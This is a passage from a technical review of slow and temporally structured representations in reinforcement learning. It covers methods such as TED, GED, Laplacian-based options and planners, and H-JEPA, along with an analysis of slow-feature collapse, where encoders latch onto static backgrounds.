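If $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the values of feature *i* in the two frames, the classifier computes the score

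$$y = c + \sum_i \left[\,|a_i z_i + b_i z'_i + d_i| - (e_i z_i + f_i)^2\,\right]$$

and converts it into a probability that the frames are consecutive. Training adjusts all the coefficients. Each term uses only one feature, so the classifier works best if every feature has a recognisable pattern over time by itself. This encourages a *disentangled* representation, in which one feature might follow the background colour and another the angle of a pole. If the colour changes, the other features should stay the same, and the policy can still use them.

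TED isn't a slowness penalty, because its classifier can also use features that change quickly. Suppose a feature is always 1 or −1 and rarely switches. With $a_i = b_i = 1$ and the other coefficients at zero, its term is 2 for nearly all consecutive frames but averages only 1 for random pairs. If the feature instead switches at every frame, setting $b_i = -1$ again makes its term 2 for consecutive frames and 1 on average for random pairs. The classifier can use either feature equally well, although the slow one has a Δ close to 0 and the fast one has a Δ of 4. Results for TED therefore show whether information about time helps, but don't isolate the effect of slowness.

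### Changed colours

Dunion and colleagues tested TED on simulated control tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a robotic finger and reaching for a point with a robot arm. They trained agents on one set of colours, switched to colours the agents had never seen, and let them continue learning. Performance just after the switch measures zero-shot generalisation, and later performance shows how quickly the agents adapt.

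The researchers added TED to two existing methods, RAD and SVEA, both of which already train on altered copies of images. TED improved generalisation in every task, and in many tasks performance did not fall when the colours changed. In the pole task, the performance of RAD with TED fell at first but recovered faster than that of the other methods. Some of those methods never fully recovered, although they had done just as well in training. In many tasks, RAD with TED also achieved higher returns than RAD trained on both sets of colours from the start, which had more variation to learn.

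To check whether the features were disentangled, the researchers generated pairs of observations that shared one property, such as the background colour, and differed randomly in the rest. A linear classifier then predicted the shared property from the differences between the representations. The disentanglement score is the classifier's accuracy, with a maximum of 1. TED raised this score in all six comparisons, for example from 0.56 to 0.79 for RAD in the finger task.

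But the score doesn't fully explain the results. CURL, a contrastive method that matches altered copies of the same image, scored 0.89 in the finger task and still recovered more slowly than TED. In the pole task with SVEA's larger encoder, CURL scored 0.92 and TED only 0.64, but TED again recovered faster.

Further tests in the pole task showed that both the timing information and the form of the classifier contributed. With an ordinary linear classifier, agents still improved on RAD, but less than with TED. Using only one of the two sources of non-consecutive pairs also gave a smaller improvement. The method was fairly sensitive to the weight of its loss. A weight of 100 worked best and 200 was still good, but agents generalised less well with a weight of 50.

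*Disentangling Latent Representations in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Haket, 2025) introduces GED, a successor to TED. GED replaces TED's fixed formula with a small neural network for each feature and allows more choice in how to select non-consecutive pairs. Haket repeated the three tasks above with RAD and added harder versions in which the colours changed abruptly or gradually during an episode.

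With changing colours, RAD alone failed to learn a useful policy in the pole and finger tasks, while TED and GED both succeeded. In the pole task, the performance of both methods dropped at the switch to unseen colours and then recovered. In the finger task, GED's performance remained consistent, but TED's fell sharply when the colours changed gradually. The results for the robot arm were mixed.

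Haket also measured how much a change of colour affected the Q-values. For 10,000 pairs of observations with the same state but different colours, the thesis reports the average absolute difference in estimated value for the same action:

| Task | RAD, fixed colours | TED, fixed | GED, fixed | TED, gradual change | GED, gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 47.5 | 10.6 | 15.9 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
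| Finger | 11.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Robot arm | – | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 2.8 |

"Fixed" means the colours stay the same during an episode. The numbers are only comparable within a row, because values have a different scale in each task. On average, both methods made the Q-values depend far less on colour than RAD did. RAD's errors varied widely between its five runs, with a standard deviation of 41 in the pole task and 20 in the finger task, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

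### New levels and changing friction

Procgen levels differ in both layout and appearance. Dunion and colleagues added TED to PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, and tested it on two Procgen platform games, coinrun and jumper. The agents trained on 100 difficult levels and then moved to 100 new ones, again with further training. In both games, agents with TED adapted faster and eventually performed about as well as they had on the training levels, which agents with PPO alone did not. The researchers reported better performance immediately after the switch only in jumper, so most of the benefit was faster adaptation rather than zero-shot generalisation.

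Haket got a different result on easier coinrun levels. PPO alone learned fastest and showed no noticeable drop on new levels, so an auxiliary loss had little to improve. GED learned more slowly but reached similar returns, with more variation between runs on the new levels. TED did worse than both during training and didn't improve afterwards. The difference in difficulty may explain why the two studies disagree, but with five runs per method, chance may also have contributed.

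The least favourable result comes from a top-down racing game in which the track's friction changed during each episode. Agents trained on 100 tracks and then drove on 100 new ones. All the methods performed about the same early in training, but PPO on its own later performed much better and kept its lead on the new tracks, whether friction changed abruptly or gradually. Giving GED's classifier the time step or the agent's action as an extra input didn't close the gap. Haket concluded that the disentanglement loss probably interfered with learning the policy.

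The number of training tracks may explain why this result seems to contradict the TORCS study, where temporal losses made agents generalise to new tracks. The TORCS agents trained on a single track and could easily have memorised it. Training on 100 tracks already discourages an agent from relying on the details of any one track, so an auxiliary loss may add less. This explanation is untested, because neither study varied the number of training tracks, and the studies also used different learning algorithms and temporal losses.

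### New goals in the same maze

Researchers at the University of Alberta studied which properties of a representation make it useful for new tasks. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022) trained 150 encoders in a maze and tested each on 173 goals, one for every open cell. *Feature Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Miahi, 2022) added another loss, which brought the total to 165 encoders and 28,545 encoder-goal pairs.

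The researchers first trained each encoder as part of a Q-learning agent that had to reach one goal. They then froze the encoder and trained a new value network for every goal, for 100,000 steps each. The image showed the agent's position but not the goal, so the agent couldn't have found a new goal without this extra training. An encoder transferred successfully if an agent using it learned faster than one that learned everything from scratch.

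Transferring encoders to new goals was surprisingly difficult. An encoder with ReLU, the most common activation function, performed 12% worse than learning from scratch when it had no auxiliary loss. With the best auxiliary loss, which estimated values for five other goals, performance was 26% better than learning from scratch. Many ReLU encoders worked well for goals close to the original one and badly for distant ones. Another activation function, FTA, sorts each output into one of 20 bins so that most features are zero. Encoders with FTA transferred more consistently, often without any auxiliary loss.

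These results are for value networks that can combine features nonlinearly. When the value estimate was a weighted sum of ReLU features, the best encoder reached only 71% of the performance of learning from scratch. The error bounds for Laplacian features apply to weighted sums, but an encoder trained partly on reward for one goal may learn features quite different from Laplacian ones.

### Are consecutive states closer than random ones?

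One of the six properties in the study, *dynamics awareness*, is close to a direct measure of slowness. The researchers collected 1,000 transitions from an agent that moved at random. They compared the average distance between the representations of consecutive states, $d_{\text{next}}$, with the average distance between random pairs, $d_{\text{random}}$:

$$\text{dynamics awareness} = \frac{d_{\text{random}} - d_{\text{next}}}{d_{\text{random}}}$$

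If consecutive states are 0.1 apart and random ones are 1 apart, the value is 0.9. If the representation is unrelated to the order of states, the value is about 0. Shrinking all the features by the same factor doesn't change the value.

With squared distances, the measure for a single feature would equal *C*, the correlation between its values at successive steps. For the five-cell corridor with a randomly moving agent, *C* is 0.81 for the half wave and 0.31 for the full wave.

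The encoders that transferred best had fairly high dynamics awareness, but never the highest. They also scored well on *diversity* and *complexity reduction*. Diversity is high when the representation separates states even if their values are similar. Complexity reduction is high when values change little per unit of distance in the representation, so the value network has a simpler function to learn.

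Slowness can conflict with diversity and complexity reduction. Across the encoders, dynamics awareness had a correlation of −0.44 with diversity and −0.39 with complexity reduction. This may be why the slowest representations weren't the best. A very slow representation can place neighbouring states so close together that the value network has difficulty distinguishing them.

These are correlations between properties and performance, and most of the encoders had no slowness loss. Miahi trained encoders with a loss designed to increase dynamics awareness.

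### Training for slowness directly

The loss was the graph drawing objective from the section on value functions, with different weights on the terms that pull neighbours together and push random pairs apart. This test comes closest in this section to isolating the effect of slowness, because the agents differed from the comparison group only in having this loss.

Adding the loss improved transfer with all three encoders (ReLU with 32 features, ReLU with 640 features, and FTA). The small ReLU encoder improved most. It now performed well for distant goals as well as nearby ones and roughly matched the best existing method. The large ReLU encoder still didn't beat learning from scratch. The weight of the loss had to be chosen to suit the encoder, and ranged from 1 for the small ReLU encoder to 0.0001 for FTA.

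Even here, the pull between neighbours may not explain all of the improvement. Miahi also tested a loss that kept the repulsion between random pairs but replaced the slowness term with one for complexity reduction. This also improved the small ReLU encoder, although it made the other two much worse. Without an auxiliary loss, ReLU encoders often represented all states by vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, which was associated with poor transfer. Repulsion corrects this with or without a slowness term. The thesis doesn't include a test of repulsion alone, so we can't tell how much slowness added.

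Extending the penalty over longer intervals made transfer worse. Another version of the loss pulled together the representations of states that were about ten steps apart on average. It gave the worst transfer of all the auxiliary losses for both ReLU encoders, even though it increased their dynamics awareness. It also greatly lowered diversity and complexity reduction. In a maze of 15 by 15 cells, ten steps can take an agent most of the way to a goal, so the loss gave similar representations to many states that the agent needed to distinguish. Shortening the interval improved the results considerably.

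Gains credited to a temporal loss can come from another part of the method. Augmented temporal contrast (ATC), a contrastive method, trains the encoder to match frames three steps apart, after randomly shifting both images by a few pixels. It was one of only two existing losses that helped ReLU encoders transfer well to all goals. But when Miahi removed the image shifts, performance with the small ReLU encoder fell sharply, while dynamics awareness rose. Image shifts without any contrastive loss did about as well as the full method. Most of ATC's benefit for the small ReLU encoder therefore seems to have come from the shifts.

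### Different versions of Atari games

A maze is a favourable setting for slowness, because the agent moves one cell at a time and the walls never change. To see whether the same properties mattered elsewhere, Wang and colleagues studied three Atari games that each have several built-in versions. In Freeway, for example, the player crosses a road, and other versions have heavier traffic, trucks or faster vehicles, which change both the appearance and the dynamics of the game.

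The researchers trained Rainbow, an improved Q-learning agent, on the standard version of each game for 200 million frames. They then froze its encoder and trained new value estimates on the other versions for 10 million frames. The encoders generally transferred well, with high complexity reduction and medium diversity, as in the maze. But their dynamics awareness was medium to low. It was higher than an untrained network's in Freeway but substantially lower in Space Invaders and Breakout.

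This shows that an encoder can transfer well without being especially slow, but not that a slowness loss would have harmed Rainbow, which was trained without one. The researchers suggest that the type of game matters. In Freeway, the traffic moves the same way whatever the player does, much as the walls of the maze stay in place. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the player gradually clears the screen of objects, so a good player keeps changing the scene.

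## Do slow features help agents explore, reach new goals and plan far ahead?

A robot crossing a maze makes hundreds of small movements, and most of what changes along the way has little to do with its progress. In Visual AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant walks through a maze by moving eight joints. In a typical recording from *H-JEPA*, the ant's position completed a cycle about every 35 frames and its body posture about every 4. A slow representation therefore keeps the ant's position and drops its posture.

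Slow features make it easier to measure progress towards a goal. Suppose a representation has 2 features for a simulated ant's position and 27 for its body, all independent and with unit variance. The squared distance between two random states then averages 58, of which position accounts for only 4. If the ant reaches the goal in an unrelated posture, the squared distance is still about 54. Moving the ant to the right place therefore does little to reduce the distance that the planner is trying to minimise.

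The agent's posture still matters for deciding which leg to move next, so all four methods in this section use slow features to set goals or measure distances, but choose movements from more detailed information.

### Subgoals in a slow space

*Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) splits an agent into two policies. Every *c* steps (10, 20 or 50, depending on the task), the high-level policy chooses a subgoal, a point in a two-dimensional representation. The low-level policy receives the full state and the subgoal, and its reward is higher the closer the next state's representation is to the subgoal. The high-level policy learns from the task's reward.

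The encoder learns alongside both policies, with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\phi(s_t) - \phi(s_{t+1})\|^2 + \max\big(0,\; m - \|\phi(s_t) - \phi(s_{t+c})\|^2\big)\right]$$

The first term is the usual slowness penalty. The second pushes apart states separated by *c* steps until their squared distance reaches the margin *m*.

Suppose *m* is 1 and *c* is 20. A constant feature has a loss of 1. A feature that follows the ant's position and changes by 0.05 per step moves by 1 in 20 steps, so its loss is 0.05² = 0.0025. A joint angle that swings back to the same value every 20 steps has a higher loss than a constant, because the second term stays at 1 and the movement adds to the first. Noise also has a loss of at least 1, since it changes as much in one step as in 20. The loss therefore favours features that change little at each step but keep going in the same direction. It also discourages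 slow-feature collapse, because it pushes apart states from the same episode.

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect better exploration. Before the agent has found any reward, the high-level policy chooses subgoals at random. Suppose that feature *i* can change by at most $r_i$ in *c* steps, and that subgoals lie within $r_g$ of the current state. Without subgoals for this feature, its change is uniformly distributed and has variance $r_i^2/3$. With subgoals, the variance becomes

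$$r_i^2 - \frac{2r_i^3}{3r_g} \;\text{ if } r_i \leq r_g, \qquad \frac{r_g^2}{3} \;\text{ if } r_i > r_g$$

If $r_g$ is 4, the variance of a slow feature with $r_i = 1$ rises from 0.33 to 0.83. Most of its subgoals are out of reach, so the agent moves as far as it can towards them instead of dithering. The variance of a fast feature with $r_i = 10$ drops from 33 to 5.3, because the subgoals now restrict its range. By the theorem, if only *k* features can have subgoals, choosing the *k* slowest gives the best coverage, meaning that the explored states most closely match a very wide Gaussian.

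The proof assumes that the features are independent, the environment is deterministic and the low-level policy is already optimal. It also assumes that a feature with small changes per step can't change much in *c* steps. This last assumption fits the ant poorly, because its joints move quickly but within a narrow range, while its position can drift across the whole maze. The theorem covers choosing features from a given list, not learning them with a network.

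The first experiment was closer to these assumptions. The agent moved along a chain of 64 states without any reward. It received the number of its state in binary, so the last digit changed often and the first rarely. Agents with slow subgoals covered the chain fastest, and agents whose subgoals used the last digit were slowest.

In simulated robot tasks, the method learned faster and reached better results than most of its competitors. In Ant Maze it reached a 100% success rate after 1.5 million steps, fewer than half as many as NOR needed. NOR is another hierarchical method that learns its subgoal space, but it aims to limit the performance lost by using subgoals. In the ant tasks, NOR's features changed 2.1 to 3.6 times as much per step as the slow features. However, Li and colleagues ran NOR with its published code, so other differences between the methods may have contributed to the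 results.

The Ant Push task shows how the subgoals help. A movable block stands between the ant and the goal, and walking straight ahead pushes it into the only passage. The reward is the negative distance to the goal, which encourages the ant to walk straight ahead. An agent without a hierarchy got stuck. The hierarchical agent went left, pushed the block to the right and then reached the goal. Its two learned features closely resembled the ant's coordinates in the maze.

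The slow subgoals helped less when the robot was a simple point. EMI, an exploration method without a hierarchy, did equally well in that maze. A point has no limbs, so its state contains little besides its position and hardly any fast-changing information to remove.

Li and colleagues also tested transfer between tasks. They copied the encoder and low-level policy from one task to another, added a new high-level policy, and kept training all the components. Agents learned faster and performed better at the end of training in all three transfers, including one from Ant Maze to a four-room maze four times as large. This is encouraging for new layouts and goals, but it isn't zero-shot generalisation, because the agents trained on the new task. The robot also stayed the same. Li and colleagues transferred the encoder and low-level policy together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

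### Options from slow features

A subgoal is the place the agent should go next. An *option* is a reusable behaviour that lasts for many steps, such as crossing a room, together with a rule for when it ends. Wayfarer, the Atari agent that Lintunen and Machado introduced in 2026, derives its options from Laplacian features and learns everything while it plays.

It has three networks, each with its own encoder:

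1. The representation network learns Laplacian features with the ALLO loss. A second output, or head, on the same encoder has an inverse dynamics loss for the first action between two frames, which encourages the encoder to represent things the agent can control.
2. The skill network learns two options for each feature except the constant one. If $u$ is the feature, one option has the reward $u(x_{t+n}) - u(x_t)$ for a stretch of *n* steps, and the other has the negative of this.
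3. The main network estimates the value of every ordinary action and every option, using the game's own reward. If it selects an option, that option controls the game until it ends, which happens with a fixed probability at each step.

In the five-cell corridor from earlier, the half wave would give one option that goes to the left wall and one that goes to the right wall. The full wave would give one option that goes to the middle and one that goes to the nearest end.

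Options like these save a lot of time in long corridors. In a corridor of 50 cells, a random walker that starts at one end takes 2,450 steps on average to reach the other end, while an option takes 49. Options also save time in the two rooms with a narrow door, where an option that increases the slowest feature leads the agent through the door.

Wayfarer also trains on data from its options. When an option starts, the replay buffer records that choice, and for each later step it records the ordinary action the option took. The main network can therefore learn to reproduce useful behaviour with ordinary actions, which matters because the options change whenever the representation does. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and few rewards, the agent preferred options in rooms it had just discovered and later relied more on ordinary actions.

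Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games that require difficult exploration or have long delays between actions and rewards. They trained it five times on each game, for 200 million frames, and reported scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Wayfarer's median over the games was 0.69 and its mean was 0.54. It outperformed Rainbow and IQN, another improved version of Q-learning. Overall, it did about as well as DreamerV3, which learns a world model and collects data from several copies of the game at once. DreamerV3 had a higher mean, partly because of a very high score in Beam Rider. None of the agents got a positive score in Pitfall!

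The options account for a good part of this. After 100 million frames, the full agent's median score was 2.51 times that of a version without options, and its mean score was 1.21 times as high. When Wayfarer used options only to explore and didn't learn their values, it remained competitive in the games that are hardest to explore but did worse overall. Removing the inverse dynamics head also lowered the scores. These tests used three runs per game and didn't compare the options with options from features that aren't slow.

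Some options covered long distances. In Private Eye, the player has to find a gun, which takes about 600 correct decisions with ordinary actions. By 6% of the way through training, the option for the slowest feature reached the gun by itself.

Lintunen and Machado also took two options from early in training on Montezuma's Revenge, when the agent had seen only the first room, and ran them in other rooms. One moved right and climbed down ladders, the other moved left along ropes, and both avoided the skulls that kill the player. This is zero-shot transfer of a skill, but the researchers selected the two examples and didn't report success rates. The result also isn't direct evidence that the slow features themselves generalise, because an option uses them to compute its reward during training but not to choose its actions.

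### Planning with distances that follow the maze

Wayfarer has to learn the value of its options from rewards. A planner with a world model can instead work out a route to a new goal when it receives one. With this method, called *decision-time planning*, the agent simulates many possible action sequences before each action and picks the one that ends closest to the goal. Small errors in the model add up and make long simulations unreliable, so the agent needs intermediate goals that are close enough to simulate. It also needs a measure of distance that takes walls into account.

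*Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* presents a planner called ALPS that gets both from the same features. It divides each Laplacian feature by the square root of its eigenvalue:

$$\psi_i(s) = \frac{u_i(s)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}$$

The squared distance between two states is then proportional to their *commute time*, the average number of steps a random walker takes to go from one to the other and back.

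The five-cell corridor shows why the scaling matters. When all the features have unit variance, the squared distance between any two different cells is 10, so neighbouring cells are as far apart as the two ends. Scaling gives the slow features more weight. Neighbours still have a squared distance of 10, but the two ends are now at 40, and these distances equal the commute times.

ALPS first uses a fixed set of recordings, without rewards, to learn 32 Laplacian features and a model that predicts the next state. It also trains a *behaviour prior*, a policy that imitates the recordings and suggests how to reach a state up to 50 steps away. It then clusters the recorded states by their scaled features and connects clusters if the recordings contain transitions between them. ALPS used 64 to 128 clusters in the robot mazes.

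When ALPS receives a goal, it plans as follows:

1. Find the shortest path through the graph of clusters, from the current cluster to the one that contains the goal.
2. Take the centre of the next cluster on this path as the subgoal, or the goal itself in the last cluster.
3. Use the behaviour prior to propose a sequence of 20 actions, and add noise to get 500 variations.
4. Simulate each variation with the model, and add up the squared distances to the subgoal in the scaled features plus a small penalty for large actions.
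5. Create new variations around the best 15%, and repeat this five times in all.
6. Carry out the first action of the resulting sequence and plan again.

The researchers compared ALPS with PcLast, an earlier planner with the same general structure. PcLast learns its representation with a contrastive loss on states a few steps apart. To make the comparison fair, they removed the behaviour prior from ALPS. Both planners had to move a point through small mazes within 30 actions, using images of its position. The table gives success rates in per cent:

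| Maze | PcLast, no subgoals | PcLast, 16 clusters | ALPS, no subgoals | ALPS, 16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 51 | 62 | 94 | 97 |
| Rooms | 30 | 57 | 92 | 96 |
| Spiral | 35 | 60 | 91 | 94 |

In these mazes, the choice of representation mattered more than the subgoals. Without subgoals, ALPS did better than PcLast by 43 to 62 percentage points. Adding subgoals improved ALPS by only 3 or 4 points, and PcLast by 11 to 27. This suggests that a planner benefits from distances that remain accurate over long ranges. The comparison doesn't test slow features against features that ignore time, because PcLast's loss also uses the order of frames.

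Subgoals were much more important in larger mazes. In OGBench, a set of robot tasks with new goals and fixed recordings, an episode in the larger ant mazes can last 1,000 steps, while ALPS simulates only 20. In one large ant maze, ALPS succeeded in 95% of attempts with subgoals and 11% without. The subgoals came from the Laplacian features, so removing the subgoals also removed one use of those features. The behaviour prior was also essential, because random variations alone could not make the ant walk.

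The planner did especially well when the maze was very large or the recordings contained only short routes. In a giant ant maze where ALPS had to combine short routes, it succeeded in 92% of attempts, compared with 2% for the best of six methods that had no model. For a humanoid robot in a giant maze, the figures were 62% and 3%. With images instead of exact states, ALPS succeeded in 55% of attempts in the giant ant maze, and the other methods never succeeded.

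One of ALPS's two clear weaknesses appears in mazes with teleporters that send the robot to a random exit, because one of the exits is a dead end. The Laplacian treats connections as if they worked in both directions, so it places the entrances and exits close together. ALPS then steers the robot into a teleporter when the goal is near an exit, despite the risk of getting trapped. This is an example of the problem with irreversible transitions described earlier.

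ALPS's other weakness was moving several objects. It succeeded in 68% of attempts with one cube but only 2% with two, where the best other method reached 40%. The researchers attribute this to the features describing the arrangement of the whole scene, so two situations with the same arm movement can be placed far apart if an unused cube lies somewhere else.

### A hierarchy that predicts further and further ahead

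H-JEPA combines several *joint-embedding predictive architectures*, or JEPAs, which are world models that predict future representations instead of pixels. It has no slowness penalty. Each level has its own encoder and learns by predicting its next representation from earlier ones and the actions in between. SIGReg prevents the representations from collapsing.

In H-JEPA, one prediction step covers 5 environment steps at level 1, 10 at level 2 and 20 at level 3. The encoder at each level receives the representation from the level below. The prediction error also trains the encoder, so a level can reduce its loss by leaving out whatever it can't predict over its interval. This tends to remove fast details, so results for H-JEPA are evidence about slow features rather than about slowness penalties.

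Planning starts from an image of the goal. The top level searches for a sequence of abstract actions whose final predicted representation is as close as possible to the goal's. The first predicted representation in that sequence becomes the subgoal for the level below. That level searches for its own actions, passing its predictions through the higher level's encoder to compare them with the subgoal. The lowest level, level 1, outputs joint movements. The robot carries out 10 steps, then the planner starts again.

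In Visual AntMaze, the start and goal were three maze cells apart, which took an expert policy 82 steps on average. LeWM, a single-level model, succeeded in 18% of attempts. H-JEPA reached 39% with two levels, 73% with three and 63% with four. Each result is an average over three training runs and 50 tasks. The three-level planner also needed less computation than the single-level one.

### When do higher levels drop fast detail?

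To find out what information each level kept, the researchers trained small networks to predict parts of the true state from the representations. In AntMaze, the ant's posture became harder to recover at higher levels, but its position remained easy to recover. The result was similar in a simple four-room navigation environment containing a second dot that was irrelevant to the task and jumped to a random place every 35 steps on average. Higher levels kept less information about this dot but retained the agent's position.

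Level 2 lost information about the fast parts of the state in three of six environments, the ones where the parts differed most in speed. The researchers measured this difference by calculating the average frequency of each part of the state and dividing the highest by the lowest. The ratio was between 3.1 and 12.7 in the three environments with losses, which were AntMaze, the four-room environment and a humanoid maze. It was between 1.2 and 1.6 in two simulated manipulation tasks and a collection of real robot videos, where level 2 kept nearly everything.

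A twofold difference is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb, but no environment had a ratio between 1.6 and 3.1, so the exact threshold is unknown. Frequency is also only a proxy for predictability. A wheel that turns quickly at a constant speed is easy to predict, so a higher level might well keep it.

Success also depended on the training data. When trained on recordings of aimless exploration in AntMaze, a two-level model succeeded in 11% of attempts and a single-level model in 18%. When the data mixed exploration with goal-directed walks, the two-level model reached 54% and the single-level model 19%. The best two-level result, 67%, came from training level 1 on exploration and level 2 on goal-directed walks. Swapping the two datasets reduced success to 2%. This is probably because exploration covers more of the joints' possible movements, which helps level 1, while steady walks provide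 motion that level 2 can predict over longer intervals.

### Slower distances or a shorter horizon?

A hierarchy like H-JEPA both measures distances in slower representations and splits a long task into short ones. The paper includes tests that separate their effects.

To test slower distances alone, the researchers planned with only level 1 of a trained H-JEPA, without subgoals, and varied only the level at which they measured distance to the goal. To test splitting alone, they used HWM, a hierarchical planner with the same training data and time steps but a single representation for all levels.

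The table gives success rates in per cent. The last two columns are for the same three-level models.

| Task | LeWM, single level | Level-3 distance, no subgoals | Full hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18 | 22 | 73 |
| Four rooms | 41 | 71 | 96 |
| Cube (picking up and placing a cube) | 32 | 14 | 60 |
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block) | 40 | 25 | 17 |

In AntMaze, the slower distance alone gained 4 points over LeWM, which is within measurement uncertainty. Splitting alone did more. H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as HWM with three levels, which puts HWM at roughly 40%. The two together did much better than either alone.

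Measurements along expert routes suggest why. The researchers scored how consistently the distance to the goal fell as the ant approached it, with 1 meaning that it fell at every step. In a two-level H-JEPA, the score was 0.48 at level 1 and 0.68 at level 2. For the distance to the next subgoal, H-JEPA and HWM both scored 0.94. Subgoals therefore give the lower level a clear direction whether or not the representation is slow. The slower representation helps the upper level, which still has to plan towards the distant goal. In one trained model, level-1 distances were almost constant except near the goal, while distances at higher levels rose smoothly along the corridors.

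In the four-room experiments, by contrast, switching only the distance measure from level 1 to level 3 raised the same model's success rate from 43% to 71%. But H-JEPA and HWM performed similarly overall, so slower representations added little once the planner had subgoals.

Slower distances didn't help in the two manipulation tasks, where the higher levels hadn't dropped the fast details. Changing from the level-1 to the level-3 distance lowered success from 25% to 14% in Cube. In Push-T, success fell from 31% to 25%, which is within the uncertainty. The full hierarchy still helped in Cube, as the table shows. In Push-T, two levels reached 45%, but deeper models failed, probably because they had too little data. The recordings are short, and a three-level model could use only 58% as many training examples as LeWM.

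H-JEPA also did somewhat better than HWM in Cube with three or four levels, and clearly better on the real robot videos. For the videos, the researchers compared its plans with the recorded movements instead of running them on a robot. The frequency ratios were below 1.6 in both settings. A separate representation for each level can therefore improve planning even when it isn't noticeably slower, so slow features may not explain all of H-JEPA's advantage over HWM.

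## What goes wrong when the slowest thing in view does not matter?

In the ant mazes of the previous section, the slow part of the view was the ant's position, which the planner needed. Many recordings contain a background that changes even more slowly, such as the kitchen behind a robot arm, which stays the same for a whole episode and differs in the next. An encoder can meet a slowness objective by representing the kitchen and leaving out the arm.

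### A dot on a noisy background

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, demonstrated the problem with a simple video of a dot moving around a square with sides of length 1. Each action sets the dot's displacement in the next frame. The researchers overlaid the images with distracting noise, either random pixels or small photographs. In one condition the noise changed every frame, and in the other it stayed the same for all 17 frames of an episode and changed only between episodes.

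They trained JEPAs on a million of these sequences, without reward. To prevent ordinary collapse, they used either variance and covariance penalties or a contrastive loss. They then trained a single linear layer to predict the dot's position from the representation.

The JEPAs ignored noise that changed every frame and tracked the dot, but they lost the dot when the noise was fixed, even though the researchers tuned the settings separately for each type and level of noise. A model that reconstructed its images still found the dot when the fixed noise was up to 1.5 times as bright.

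Another test replaced the noise with two extra dots. The agent controlled one dot, another moved at random, and the third stood still, at a different place in each episode. With variance and covariance penalties, the average position error was 0.07 for the stationary dot but 0.28 for the controlled one. Always guessing the centre of the square gives an error of 0.30, so one stationary dot was enough to keep the representation from capturing much about the controlled dot's position.

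### Why copying the background gives zero loss

Suppose the encoder copies a few noise pixels into its features and ignores the dot. If the noise is fixed, each part of the loss is zero:

- **Prediction:** The next representation is identical to the current one, so a predictor that outputs its input and ignores the action makes no error.
- **Variance:** Every episode has different noise, so the features vary across a batch of episodes as much as the penalty requires.
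- **Covariance:** The noise pixels are independent of each other, so the features are uncorrelated.

Copying the fixed noise also lowers the contrastive loss, because the noise identifies which frames belong together. This fails if the noise is redrawn every frame, because the best prediction for each new pixel is then its mean, which leaves a squared error of 1 for each unit-variance feature.

These JEPAs had no slowness penalty, but when the predictor outputs its input unchanged, the prediction loss becomes $\|z_{t+1} - z_t\|^2$, which is the slowness penalty. Adding an explicit penalty would make the problem worse. A JEPA can also reach zero prediction loss by representing the dot, because it can use the action to predict where the dot will go. A slowness penalty does not use the action and penalises a representation of the dot whenever the dot moves, so it always favours the fixed noise.

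The graph of states leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the robot patrols its corridor in many episodes, and in each one the walls have one of 100 colours. A state is now a colour and a position, and no step changes the colour, so the graph has 100 separate pieces. Its Laplacian has 100 independent eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero, all of which depend only on colour. An encoder with 32 features can use all of them for colour and leave none for position. The error bound that Giorgi and colleagues proved doesn't apply here, because it requires that the agent can reach any state from any other.

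This problem disappears when there is only one wall colour. But the usual way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar surroundings is to train it in many different ones, and that variety makes the shortcut available.

### Defining slow-feature collapse

The appendix of *H-JEPA* turns the example into a general argument. It divides the contents of a video into three kinds:

- The *background* is constant within an episode, varies between episodes and is visible in every frame.
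- The *foreground* is whatever the agent controls, such as a robot arm. It may be partly unpredictable, for example when the gripper touches an object.
- *Distractors* move unpredictably and independently of the agent's actions, like people walking past.

An encoder has slow-feature collapse if its output depends only on the background. The degree of collapse depends on how much of the representation's variance occurs within episodes:

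$$\chi = \frac{\text{variance within episodes}}{\text{total variance}}$$

At exact collapse, χ is 0. If nine features encode the wall colour, one tracks the robot's position, and all ten are independent with unit variance, χ is about 0.1.

When the goal is in the same room, the nine colour features have the same values in the current image and the goal image, so they don't directly distort a planner's measure of the distance to the goal. They do harm because they leave little of the representation to encode the robot.

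### Why penalties on the overall distribution can't exclude it

Whitening, variance and covariance penalties, and SIGReg all constrain the distribution of representations over the whole dataset. They take no account of which representations came from the same episode. *H-JEPA* includes a proof that no penalty of this kind can exclude slow-feature collapse. The proof constructs a collapsed encoder as follows:

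1. Read the background from the frame.
2. Convert it to a number between 0 and 1, so that the numbers for different episodes are spread evenly over this range.
3. Convert that number to a vector with whatever distribution the penalty requires, such as a Gaussian. One number is enough, because its decimal places can supply as many independent numbers as necessary.
4. Use a predictor that outputs its input.

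All frames in an episode get the same vector, so the prediction error is zero. Across episodes, the vectors have exactly the required distribution, so the penalty is zero too.

The proof assumes that backgrounds vary continuously. A real dataset has a finite number of scenes, so the match isn't perfect, but a statistical test on a small batch can't detect the difference. The construction fails completely only if every episode has the same background. This is why SIGReg was enough in the previous section's simulated tasks, which had a fixed camera and background.

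### Why training settles on the background

A collapsed solution can exist without training finding it. A second theorem in *H-JEPA* shows that no predictor's error can fall below the variation in the next representation that remains when the complete current state and the action are known. This minimum is zero for the background but positive for distractors and for an arm that sometimes slips, so encoding the distractors or the arm raises the loss.

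But if the arm moves exactly as commanded, representing it can also give a loss of zero. The theorem doesn't establish which of the two solutions training will reach, but in practice it reached the collapsed one. The researchers trained 15 models on real robot videos without an inverse dynamics loss, testing five SIGReg weights. They then gave each predictor the actions from a different episode and measured how much its predictions changed. In all 15 models, the relative change fell below 0.05 during training, so the predictor had learned to copy its input.

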